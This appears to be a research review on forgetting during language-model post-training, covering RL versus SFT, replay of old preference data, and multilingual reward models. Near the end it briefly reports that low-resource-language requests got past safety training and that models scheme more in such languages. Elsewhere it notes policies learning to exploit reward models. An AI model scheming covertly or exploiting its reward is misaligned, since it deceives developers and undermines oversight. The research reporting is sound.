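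Part of the problem may come from how the model answers rather than from forgetting. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models, both general-purpose and reasoning-tuned, on conditions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or mentioning AI three times. Reasoning explicitly before answering could make models less likely to meet these conditions. One proposed remedy is a classifier that decides whether a request needs reasoning. If that works, the model still had the ability, but its way of answering interfered with it.

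Models are especially poor at following instructions about their reasoning, the text they write before answering. In *ReasonIF* (2025), even the best open model followed instructions about matters such as language, format and length in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces. This is a single measurement, so it can't show whether reasoning training damaged the ability or the models never had it. It also covers only the reasoning, which many users never read.

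Training can improve instruction following directly. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between reasoning and instruction following, and a way to reduce it through further reinforcement learning that uses the model's own internal signals. The paper reports significantly better instruction following with no loss of reasoning performance, so the two abilities seem able to coexist when training includes both.

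### Questions that turn from right to wrong

Zeng and colleagues found that a model can forget roughly as many problems as it learns, which an average score hides. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that this matters most for knowledge, since remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Like Zeng and colleagues, they give a model the same questions before and after training. They measure the share that go from right to wrong (F) separately from the share that go from wrong to right.

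Guessing also makes answers change. On questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues assume that the model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. With four options, there is then one lucky guess for every three wrong answers. They estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

where a is accuracy, and subtract it from F. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions rises from 60% to 62% because the model gains 100 answers and loses 80. F_chance is then 0.4/3 × 0.38, or about 5%, so luck would account for about 51 of the 80 lost answers and leave 29 as forgetting. The same amount comes off the gains.

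Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 public benchmarks. The table shows the corrected shares of questions lost and gained for five models. The common-sense questions include some about everyday physical tasks.

| Model | Training | All questions: lost / gained | Common sense: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, 8B | Mathematics | 28.8% / 4.2% | 28.5% / 5.7% |
| Nemotron code reasoning, 7B | Programming | 17.7% / 6.7% | 22.1% / 5.2% |
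| OpenThinker3, 7B | Broad reasoning mixture | 8.4% / 9.7% | 9.5% / 6.7% |
| QwQ, 32B | Reasoning | 5.4% / 10.3% | 3.2% / 8.9% |
| INTELLECT-2, 32B | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 1.3% / 1.4% | 1.9% / 1.7% |

OpenThinker3 lost the ability to answer 8.4% of all questions, or more than one in eight of those it could answer before. The average doesn't show this loss. After correction for guessing, the share of questions the model could answer barely changed, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

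The models with the narrowest training data lost the most. OpenMath2 got wrong more than two fifths of the common-sense questions that its starting model had got right. The comparison is not controlled, because the models also differ in size, starting point and training method. Harmon and colleagues suggest that broader data may explain why the OpenThinker models did better, but they found no single factor that explained all the results.

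Some losses have little to do with reasoning training. QwQ lost 15.7% of the questions in a "culture" category, which covers only sports and film recommendations, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same starting point lost 15.2%. The starting model's prompt also included worked examples to teach it the answer format, while the trained models' prompts did not, so the change of prompt may explain some of the apparent forgetting.

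The correction for guessing doesn't remove ordinary sampling noise, but INTELLECT-2's results show roughly how much remains. Harmon and colleagues think training changed that model very little, yet it lost 1.3% of questions and gained 1.4%. Losses of 8% or 28% are far larger, although smaller models may be less consistent.

Even a large loss of ability doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost the knowledge. When Harmon and colleagues read individual responses, they found that programming models sometimes buried the answer in code or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. A developer could probably fix this with much less training than reteaching the facts would take, but a user who asks a simple question and gets a program still gets a worse answer.

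### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

Two studies trained models with both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning on the same prompts and found that reinforcement learning did far less damage. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They used correct responses from stronger models for SFT on mathematics and chemistry, and GRPO without a KL penalty for reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well.

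Six benchmarks measured forgetting in common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. With reinforcement learning, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at its new task. With supervised fine-tuning, they fell substantially, most sharply after training on mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops in benchmark scores.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, obtained similar results with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses basic arithmetic to reach a target number. SFT on Countdown raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's puzzle score by 25.5 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised its puzzle score by 60.4 points and its average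 on other tasks by 0.5.

Chen and colleagues also tested conversation, which the training did not cover. The table shows how often a judge preferred the model's response to one from GPT-4.

| Training task | Llama 8B, SFT | Llama 8B, GRPO | Qwen 7B, SFT | Qwen 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.6% | 41.6% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Instruction following | 23.5% | 43.1% | 22.5% | 35.2% |
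| General knowledge | 11.6% | 41.2% | 19.9% | 36.0% |
| Countdown | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0.4% | 34.6% |

The most direct evidence in these studies about everyday requests comes from training on ten thousand arithmetic puzzles, an extremely narrow set. Both models were still almost as good at conversation after GRPO as before, whereas SFT on the same puzzles ruined them.

However, the reinforcement-learning runs were short. Two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 prompts is roughly 190 to 310 updates, while the run Zeng and colleagues studied did not collapse until around update 750. Both studies also report averages, which could hide the kind of losses Harmon and colleagues counted.

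In finished models, the advantage of reinforcement learning is harder to see. In Harmon and colleagues' tests, QwQ, whose developers emphasise reinforcement learning, showed forgetting on 5.4% of questions. A model trained from the same starting point on DeepSeek-R1's responses showed forgetting on 6.0%. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting with both methods and did not analyse them separately. Finished models usually go through several training stages on different data, so the controlled experiments are better evidence about the methods.

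### Learning from the model's own responses

Both studies attribute the difference to where the training responses come from. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning it trains the model on its own responses, whereas SFT usually trains the model to imitate responses from elsewhere, including some it would rarely produce itself.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Among the many policies that would always answer correctly, the one closest to the original keeps the two correct answers in their original proportions, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Its KL divergence from the original policy is −log 0.4, or 0.92. Supervised fine-tuning on data that always gives the second answer moves the model to an equally accurate policy with a divergence of −log 0.1, or 2.30. Shenfeld and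 colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0 converges to the closest fully correct policy that the model can represent.

Distance from the starting policy helped predict forgetting. This distance was measured as KL(π₀ ‖ π) on prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the starting policy and π is the trained one. In a small network trained to tell odd digits from even ones, a curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about classifying clothes. In the language models, it explained 71%. For the small network, it was also possible to calculate the labels that would change the policy least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that the choice of responses matters more than the algorithm.

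Chen and colleagues agree about on-policy responses but are less sure that KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across their runs, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. When their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own earlier correct answers to general-knowledge questions, the divergence was 3.0, but the model lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When the same model trained with GRPO on Countdown, the divergence was 34.9, but the model lost only 0.9 points. Divergence may not be comparable between tasks, for example because longer responses allow it to grow larger, but it could still be a good guide to forgetting within a single task.

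They also ruled out two other explanations. Removing GRPO's KL penalty did not increase forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. A simpler algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group learned less but also caused little forgetting. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model generated new correct responses at the start of each pass through the data. Using only responses from the original model did not work nearly as well, so the responses need to be regenerated as the model changes.

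On-policy training does not always protect old abilities. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues represented the old abilities and the new task as two bell curves. Reinforcement learning left the old curve largely intact when the new task was nearby, but began to cause forgetting as they moved the task further away.

### Training method and prompt selection

On this evidence, the harm from neglecting everyday requests depends heavily on the training method. A developer can leave them out of a short run of reinforcement learning on the model's own responses with little visible harm. SFT on another model's responses can destroy the ability to hold a conversation, so a developer who uses it has much more reason to include ordinary prompts.

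None of these studies isolates the effect of prompt selection. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues gave both training methods the same prompts. Harmon and colleagues compared finished models that differ in many ways. Phan and colleagues changed the mixture of prompts, but they did so by adding new tasks, some with a different kind of training objective. A direct test would train two copies of a model by the same method, for the same number of updates, on prompts drawn from one pool of hard and everyday prompts. One copy would get the prompts with the highest informativeness scores and the other a random sample. Both would then be tested on new everyday requests.

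Shenfeld and colleagues' theory suggests that such a test might find more forgetting when the selector favours hard prompts than when it draws them at random, even with on-policy training. If a model solves a prompt with probability p, the closest policy that always solves it has a KL divergence of −log p from the original. That is 0.05 for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.95, 0.69 at 0.5 and 3.0 at 0.05. Hard prompts therefore require larger changes to the policy, which would cause more forgetting if forgetting increases with the size of the change. Real training seldom takes every prompt to a pass rate of 1, and all prompts share the same weights, so these numbers indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

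Preference training can be on-policy or off-policy. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a relative of DPO, on pairs of correct and incorrect responses from other models. It caused about as much forgetting as SFT, even though it also learned from the incorrect responses. DPO on a fixed set of other models' responses may carry the same risk. Online DPO uses the policy's own responses, which should help, but some of Oh and colleagues' runs still lost a great deal of benchmark accuracy. On-policy responses are therefore not enough to prevent damage when the reward comes from an unreliable judge.

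## Llama 2-Chat and the reuse of earlier preference data

Large developers usually do preference training in several rounds. They train a model, collect preference labels on its responses, then train again, partly because labelling companies deliver their work in batches. In 2024, Interconnects, a newsletter on AI training, counted five such rounds for Meta's Llama 2, four for Nvidia's Nemotron and six for Llama 3.1. Each round leaves behind labels and responses from an older version of the model, and the developer must decide whether to train the next version on them too. Meta changed its approach while developing Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of Llama 2, after one version got worse at rhyming.

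### Training on the latest responses only

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators wrote prompts and chose between two responses from different variants of the model. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these labels in weekly batches and trained reward models on them. In the early rounds, its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, learned from the reward models by rejection sampling:

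1. The most recent version of the model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The best reward model available at the time scores them.
3. The trainer keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt.
4. The next version learns to reproduce these responses through supervised fine-tuning.

Up to and including RLHF-V3, Meta trained each version only on responses from the version immediately before it. The model kept improving overall but lost some abilities. Touvron and colleagues give one example: RLHF-V3 had more trouble than earlier versions composing rhyming lines for poems. In later rounds, they added the best responses from all earlier versions, and they report that this considerably improved performance and effectively solved the problem.

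The evidence for both the loss and the recovery is thin. Touvron and colleagues noticed the rhyming problem by reading responses, and they give no figures for how bad it was or how much the older responses helped. The reward models, labels and prompts also changed between rounds, so the older responses may not account for all of the recovery. Overall scores would not have revealed the problem. By about the third version, Llama 2-Chat was beating ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety, at least according to Meta's own reward models.

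The case is also only an analogy for prompt selection. Meta left out the responses because they were old, not because they scored low on informativeness, and requests for poems may have stayed in the training set throughout.

RLHF-V3 may not have forgotten how to rhyme in the usual sense, because Touvron and colleagues mention in passing that each new version started again from the base model. If so, RLHF-V3 never learned from RLHF-V1's poems and could inherit their qualities only through RLHF-V2. If the reward model gave little weight to rhyme, the highest-scoring poems might have rhymed a little less in each round. Touvron and colleagues did not test this explanation. But the reward models apparently continued to train on labels from all rounds, so keeping old labels was not enough to preserve rhyming in the policy.

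### Helpfulness labels in the safety reward model

Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each, but found that neither should be trained only on its own kind of label. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness labels, plus samples of Meta's safety labels and of public datasets. The safety model's training data was 90% Meta's safety labels and Anthropic's harmlessness labels, and 10% helpfulness labels.

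Touvron and colleagues found that this 10%, in effect a quota, was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. Such pairs made up 47% of Meta's safety labels. Both responses were unsafe in another 35%, and the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in only 18%. Annotators therefore often had to choose between two safe responses on grounds other than safety, and the helpfulness labels probably taught the model those grounds.

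This matters because of how Meta combined the two scores in the later rounds, when it added reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. For a prompt x and response y, the reward before rescaling was

- the safety model's score, if Meta had tagged x as likely to provoke an unsafe response or if that score was below 0.15
- the helpfulness model's score in all other cases.

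When the policy already responds safely to a tagged prompt every time, the safety model's scores alone determine which safe response to reinforce. If those scores don't reliably distinguish a considerate refusal from a curt one, the differences between them are mostly noise. The helpfulness labels that make up 10% of the safety model's training data therefore improve the training signal on the safety prompts that a selector would be most likely to classify as solved.

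The helpfulness model, which was trained on a broader mixture of data, agreed with annotators on 62.8% of Meta's safety test pairs, close to the safety model's 64.5%. On the helpfulness pairs, the safety model agreed with annotators only 56.2% of the time, against the helpfulness model's 63.2%. These figures come from two finished models with different training data, so they don't isolate the effect of the mixture.

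### Old labels in reward-model training

A preference label stays valid when the policy changes, as long as the developer's guidelines remain the same, so the developer can keep using it to train new reward models.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a small policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, the policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled them in place of humans. A second reward model, with 70 million parameters, learned from these labels. The researchers then reset the policy to its supervised starting point and trained it against the smaller reward model for 6,000 PPO steps.

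The risk in this setup is that the policy can overoptimise by learning to exploit the small model's mistakes. Its score from the small model then keeps rising while its score from the large model, which stands in for true human preferences, falls. Wolf and colleagues measured both scores on 2,000 new instructions and compared three ways of using the labels, mostly with eight random seeds each.

| Labels for the reward model | Comparisons in round four | Result in round four |
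|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than after one round |
| Equal sample from every round | 1,000 | Slightly better than the latest round only |
| All labels from every round | 4,000 | Best, especially at a KL divergence of 50 to 200 |

After a single round, the true score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. All three methods prevented this collapse by the fourth round.

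Using all the labels worked best, but it also gave the reward model four times as much data. Wolf and colleagues relate the advantage to earlier evidence that more data reduces overoptimisation. The two methods that each used 1,000 comparisons provide the fairest test of old labels. Replacing three quarters of the latest labels with older ones did no harm and may have helped a little. Wolf and colleagues did not run an experiment with 4,000 labels from the latest round, which would show whether the age of labels matters in larger datasets.

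A developer who has already paid for the old labels needs only extra computation to use them all. With 1,000 new comparisons in each of four rounds, the reward models would train on 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 comparisons per pass, instead of 4,000. The developer still needs new labels, however. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it never sees responses from the latest policy.

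Wolf and colleagues also examined whether the fixed-size sample needs to include every prompt. Their published algorithm uses the same prompts in each round, so a random sample can contain some prompts several times and miss others. If the sample takes 250 of the 1,000 prompts from each of four rounds, the chance of missing a particular prompt is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. A sample that included every prompt exactly once did only modestly better than a random one.

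This suggests that a reward model can do without a random third of its prompts when the rest are similar. The experiment does not show that a developer can safely leave out a whole group, such as all the prompts in one language, because no such group was missing and the results are averages over general instructions.

Another option is to keep the old reward models and combine them with the new one. With small reward models, averaging their scores or weights did no better than using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores had by the fourth round come close to matching training on all labels.

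Even a good reward model can't always repair a damaged policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the latest policy instead of returning to the starting point, a policy that had badly overoptimised did not recover in later rounds. Developers who reuse old labels must also still choose the prompts for reinforcement learning. If these include no requests for poems, the policy is not directly trained to rhyme, however well the reward model scores rhymes.

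### Old pairs in DPO

In DPO, old preference pairs train the policy directly. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one objective and then on another, without replaying any pairs from the first. The table shows the share of test pairs for the first objective on which the model favoured the preferred response more strongly than the original model did. A model that had learned nothing would score 50%.

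| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
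| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Forgetting depended on the objectives and their order. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training removed about two thirds of the earlier gain in helpfulness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the harmlessness labels give a much stronger signal, helpfulness training did not reduce harmlessness. Instruction following and honesty reinforced each other. A developer would therefore need to replay earlier preference data in only some of these sequences.

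Bhandari and colleagues also sorted the test pairs by how strongly the model favoured the preferred response after the first stage. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the easiest pairs lost the most preference strength. This may be because every preference shrank by the same percentage, in which case the strongest would lose the most in absolute terms, so the result doesn't necessarily show that easy preferences need protection. The same explanation roughly fits the UltraFeedback results, where preferences grew and the strongest gained the most.

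The second objective did not directly oppose the first. The cosine similarity between their gradients stayed between −0.007 and +0.028, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Bhandari and colleagues think gradual drift or the absence of the earlier data may explain the losses better. They measured gradients only in a small set of added weights, and gradients with this many components tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway.

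Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, tested replay on a longer sequence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six preference datasets in turn, including two on safety, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on each. A judge model scored the responses.

| Method | Average score after all six datasets | Average change on the first five since training on each |
|---|---|---|
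| One dataset after another, no replay | 39.72 | −9.21 |
| Ordinary replay | 49.11 | −6.66 |
| LifeAlign | 57.42 | +1.31 |
| All datasets together | 57.01 | not applicable |

Ordinary replay closed a little over half the gap between training on the datasets in turn and training on them together, but did not stop the forgetting. Two other starting models still lost 2.62 and 3.51 points on the earlier datasets when trained with replay. Because each stage combined supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the results don't separate the benefit of replaying pairs from that of replaying responses.

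LifeAlign itself keeps a random 20% of each dataset for replay and makes two further changes. The first is to multiply the DPO loss by (1 − σ(r))², where r is the implicit reward gap in favour of the preferred response. Ordinary DPO already gives less weight to pairs that the policy ranks correctly, and this factor strengthens the effect. At a gap of 3, the weight falls from about 0.05 to 0.0003. A stored pair that the policy still ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect on training, but it regains influence if that margin shrinks.

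After training on each dataset, LifeAlign also removes noise from the change in the model's weights and halves the part of the change that overlaps with earlier updates. Limiting the weight change in this way helped more than the new loss, which adjusts the emphasis on stored pairs. With neither method, the model lost 7.02 points on earlier datasets, compared with 4.47 with the new loss alone and 0.01 with the weight correction alone.

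Replaying pairs in DPO has two weaknesses. The first arises when the model from the end of one stage becomes the reference policy for the next, a common practice that Bhandari and colleagues follow. This resets the implicit reward gap on every stored pair to zero, so even pairs that the policy already ranks correctly regain the weight they had at the start of training.

The other weakness is that DPO compares two fixed responses, and the current policy may no longer generate anything like them. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred response and cuts the probability of the rejected one to a tenth of its earlier value. The difference between their log-probabilities grows by log 5, so the loss falls even though the policy has become less likely to give the preferred response. The probability lost by both goes to other responses, which the old label does not cover.

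### Old responses in supervised fine-tuning

Meta addressed the problem with rhyming by replaying earlier responses. This trains the policy directly to give a good answer again, without needing a rejected response for comparison.

In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) use topic and score to choose which responses to replay. Before reinforcement learning, the initial policy answers the training prompts. They then group similar prompts into clusters and keep the highest-scoring responses in each. During PPO, they also reward the policy for assigning these responses a high probability, with a weight of 0.01, much as InstructGPT's developers mixed in pre-training text.

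The clusters work as quotas, so a small cluster of poetry prompts gets as many places as a large cluster of factual questions, provided it has enough prompts and the clustering separates the two kinds. Within each cluster, however, selection depends on the reward model's scores. If a good kind of response scores too low, the method will leave it out.

Peng and colleagues trained a 176-billion-parameter model and tested it on 1,704 examples from the earlier supervised stage. GPT-4 judged whether each response was better or worse than the one the model gave before reinforcement learning.

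| Training | Better | Worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 16.87% | 29.28% | 53.84% |
| PPO with an advantage model | 9.70% | 8.44% | 81.86% |
| PPO with an advantage model and selective rehearsal | 10.30% | 7.95% | 81.75% |

The advantage model accounted for most of the improvement. It scores a response relative to the expected reward for the same prompt, which reduces differences in average score between types of tasks, such as programming and question answering. Peng and colleagues suspected that, without this correction, the policy was applying response patterns from high-scoring tasks to other tasks.

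Rehearsal then added about 10 wins and removed about 8 losses among the 1,704 examples, which could easily be chance. By that point, there was little forgetting left to prevent. Peng and colleagues did not combine rehearsal with the ordinary reward model, where there was more forgetting. They also did not compare their selected responses with randomly chosen ones, so the results don't show whether choosing by cluster and score works better.

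A developer who has not kept the old data may be able to recreate some of it. In an experiment from *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a very small model learned four operations on three-digit numbers one after another, and replaying data it had generated itself eliminated the forgetting. In a more realistic test with language, replaying either real or self-generated data reduced forgetting, and adding a KL penalty on the replayed text reduced it most. These experiments did not use preference data. The developer would also need to keep an earlier version of the model, because a model that has already lost a skill can't generate good examples of it.

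The main drawback of training on old responses is that it pulls the policy back towards an older model. Responses in Meta's preference data averaged 234 tokens. If the current policy gives each token of an old response of that length a probability 2% lower than the old policy did, the whole response becomes more than 100 times less likely. The current policy may still write equally good answers in different words, but supervised fine-tuning pushes it towards the old wording. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that training on responses a model would rarely produce itself can also cause forgetting.

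Old responses also reflect the reward model that selected them. The developer can rescore them with the latest reward model and drop those that no longer score well, which takes far less compute than generating new ones. Qin and colleagues avoided old responses by having the current model generate new ones for earlier prompts.

### Deciding how much to replay

Llama 2's developers used data from all earlier rounds, and LifeAlign keeps 20% of each dataset, but neither amount is a general rule. Bhandari and colleagues' results suggest that the need for earlier data depends on what the model learns next. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how the training data itself affects forgetting in alignment.

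Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, set the amount of replay by measuring how much the model is forgetting from each earlier source of data, and replay more from the sources it is forgetting. In continued pre-training, this matched or improved on carefully tuned fixed shares in balancing new learning against forgetting. They did not test it on preference data, but a developer with stored preference pairs could monitor forgetting by calculating whether the policy still favours the preferred response, without generating text or buying new labels.

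Developers can't replay data they never collected. In the invented pool of 10,000 prompts, choosing only the top-scoring prompts would leave no safety labels to replay. If 20% of each round's prompts were chosen at random instead, a developer who kept every label would have about 40 safety labels after five rounds, as many as a single uniform draw would provide.

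## Preference data for rare languages and specialist domains

For many languages, developers have hardly any preference labels to replay or select from. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) describes high-quality preference data as virtually non-existent in many of them. A selector therefore often has to score prompts in these languages with a reward model trained mostly on other languages.

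No published study appears to have measured how choosing prompts by informativeness changes language coverage in preference data. But research on multilingual training shows how far gains in one language carry over to others, and how accurately reward models judge responses in each language.

### How a score can fail in either direction

Suppose a reward model gives a response the score

r = αq + ε

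where q is the true quality of the response, α is how strongly the score reflects quality in that language, and ε is random error. If the quality of a prompt's responses has variance v and the errors have variance s², the variance of the scores is

α²v + s²

The selector sees only the total. The table shows three invented languages, all with v = 1.

| Language | α | Error variance | Score variance | Share due to quality |
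|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well served | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 80% |
| Poorly served, flat scores | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50% |
| Poorly served, scattered scores | 0.1 | 2 | 2.01 | 0.5% |

Selecting prompts with high reward variance would skip the language with flat scores and rank the language with scattered scores above the well-served one. Selecting near-ties would do the opposite, because flat scores imply a 50:50 preference and scattered scores look like confident predictions.

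The harm also depends on whether human annotators or the reward model judges responses to the selected prompts. If human annotators do, selecting prompts with widely varying scores isn't wasteful, because the new labels can correct the reward model. If the same reward model supplies the training reward, the policy learns from noise. Skipping a language because its scores barely vary is harmful in both cases, since the reward model never gets the labels that would make those scores vary more.

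### Preference training in 1, 5 and 23 languages

Dang and colleagues started from Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions in 23 languages but had no preference training. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages and collected two responses to each. One was a machine-translated English response, and a stronger multilingual model wrote the other directly in the target language. A reward model labeled the pairs and ranked the translated response lower 91% of the time, so Aya 23 largely learned from these labels to avoid text that sounds translated.

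They compared DPO on these fixed pairs with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that, like GRPO, compares new responses from the policy to the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's on 200 prompts per language. It could declare a tie, so a trained model can win less than 50% of comparisons and still be better than the starting model. The table therefore shows the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points, averaged over all 23 languages.

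| Preference data | Prompts per language | DPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 50,000 | +2.7 | +7.5 |
| 5 languages | 10,000 | +4.7 | +18.6 |
| 23 languages | about 2,200 | +9.9 | +16.0 |
| 23 languages | 10,000 | +11.2 | +16.4 |

With RLOO, the gains transferred well to languages without preference data, where the win rate was 46.3% after training on English alone and 54.9% after training on five languages. Removing the languages without preference data from the overall average leaves about 52.6% for the five training languages, so they did at least as well as the training languages. The gains transferred much less with DPO, where the corresponding win rates were 42.9% and 43.3%.

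These results suggest that a developer can leave many languages out of preference training, but only under favourable conditions. The starting model already handled all 23 languages, and the reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo in 87.3% of comparisons on average. Neither condition would hold for a language that the starting model and the reward model barely know.

More data did not always help. In the largest RLOO run, performance fell sharply after half a pass through the data, and the figure in the table comes from an earlier checkpoint. Dang and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model, which may be easier to exploit in some languages than in others.

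### Where transfer falls short

Rarer languages benefit less from training in other languages. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on reasoning problems that a program can check. Each run used about 32,000 prompts, either in a single language or in an equal mixture of 11. The table shows the average accuracy gain, in points, on new problems of the same kinds.

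| Training language | Gain in French | Gain in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21.8 | 17.3 |
| Best other language | 24.6 (Spanish) | 20.5 (Telugu) |
| Equal mixture of 11 languages | 23.2 | 20.7 |
| The language itself | 25.6 | 32.2 |

Replacing all the French prompts with Spanish ones would lower the French score by only one point, but even the best substitute for Swahili prompts would lower the Swahili score by nearly 12. The model trained on the equal mixture, which contained about 2,900 Swahili prompts, scored hardly better in Swahili than the one trained on Telugu alone, so even an equal quota can be too small. Because a program checked the answers, these results show the value of prompts in each language, not of preference labels.

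Training in one language can also reduce accuracy in another. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested models on decisions such as when to call an external tool. Adding English data for four kinds of task raised Tamil accuracy on mathematics from 55.7% to 84.3%, without any Tamil examples of those tasks. But English data for a retrieval task reduced Tamil accuracy on that task from 93.7% to 67.0%. English accuracy changed by less than 3 points, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the loss.

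Better training methods may reduce the need for preference data. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) treats each language as a separate task and trains a model to adapt to new languages. This method substantially outperformed ordinary RLHF and DPO when preference data was scarce, in tests with models of 270 million and 7 billion parameters.

### Reward-model accuracy by language

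Transfer in preference training also depends on a reward model that can judge the language. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, translated an English set of test pairs into 23 languages and measured how often reward models picked the better response. Averaged over the models, accuracy was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%). Some individual models varied far more, though GPT-4 Turbo varied less:

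| Model | Average | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.5% | French, 85.2% | Persian, 81.9% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | Spanish, 79.8% | Hebrew, 64.0% |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 70.5% | Portuguese, 75.5% | Greek, 60.5% |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 68.1% | German, 73.6% | Persian, 57.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo is a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge. The next two are trained reward models, and the last uses the implicit reward from DPO. Prompted judges scored about 3% lower on average than in English, while the other two types scored more than 8% lower. Many informativeness measures use continuous scores from those two types.

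An accuracy of 57.5% leaves very little signal in the scores. In the model r = αq + ε, if quality and error both follow bell curves and ρ² is the share of score variance due to quality, the chance of ranking two responses correctly is

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

For Tülu 2, this implies that quality accounts for about 46% of the variance in German and 5% in Persian. A selector that ranked Persian prompts by reward variance would rank them almost entirely by noise. The calculation is rough because a benchmark's pairs differ from the responses a policy samples during training.

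The benchmark probably understates the problem, because it includes no low-resource languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of judges for images and text, notes this omission and adds Bengali and Kazakh to address it. *mR3* (2025) reports that reward models still perform worse in other languages than in English.

An evaluator can be accurate within each language and still give scores that aren't comparable between languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. Languages with less text on the web tended to receive higher scores. For reward models, the rank correlation between the amount of web text and the score was −0.81. When one threshold was applied to every language, the share of responses above it differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Evaluators tended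 to give higher scores when they were less certain, but this didn't fully explain the pattern.

Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt does not change GRPO's advantages or Bradley-Terry preferences, which depend only on differences between scores, but it does change a pass rate based on a threshold. Suppose 80% of the responses to an English prompt score above the threshold, and the same responses in Hindi score one standard deviation higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, the Hindi pass rate is about 97%. The chance that all eight sampled responses pass would then be 77%, compared with 17% in English, so a selector would drop the Hindi prompt as solved much more often.

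### Refusals in poorly served languages

Refusals also appear to be less reliable in these languages. Dang and colleagues cite earlier research in which requests in low-resource languages got past models' safety training. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) did not measure refusals, but it found higher average scores for scheming (covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's) in low-resource languages. The paper suggests that safety training concentrated in English and Chinese may have a weaker effect in other languages, but notes that translation may have contributed to the result.

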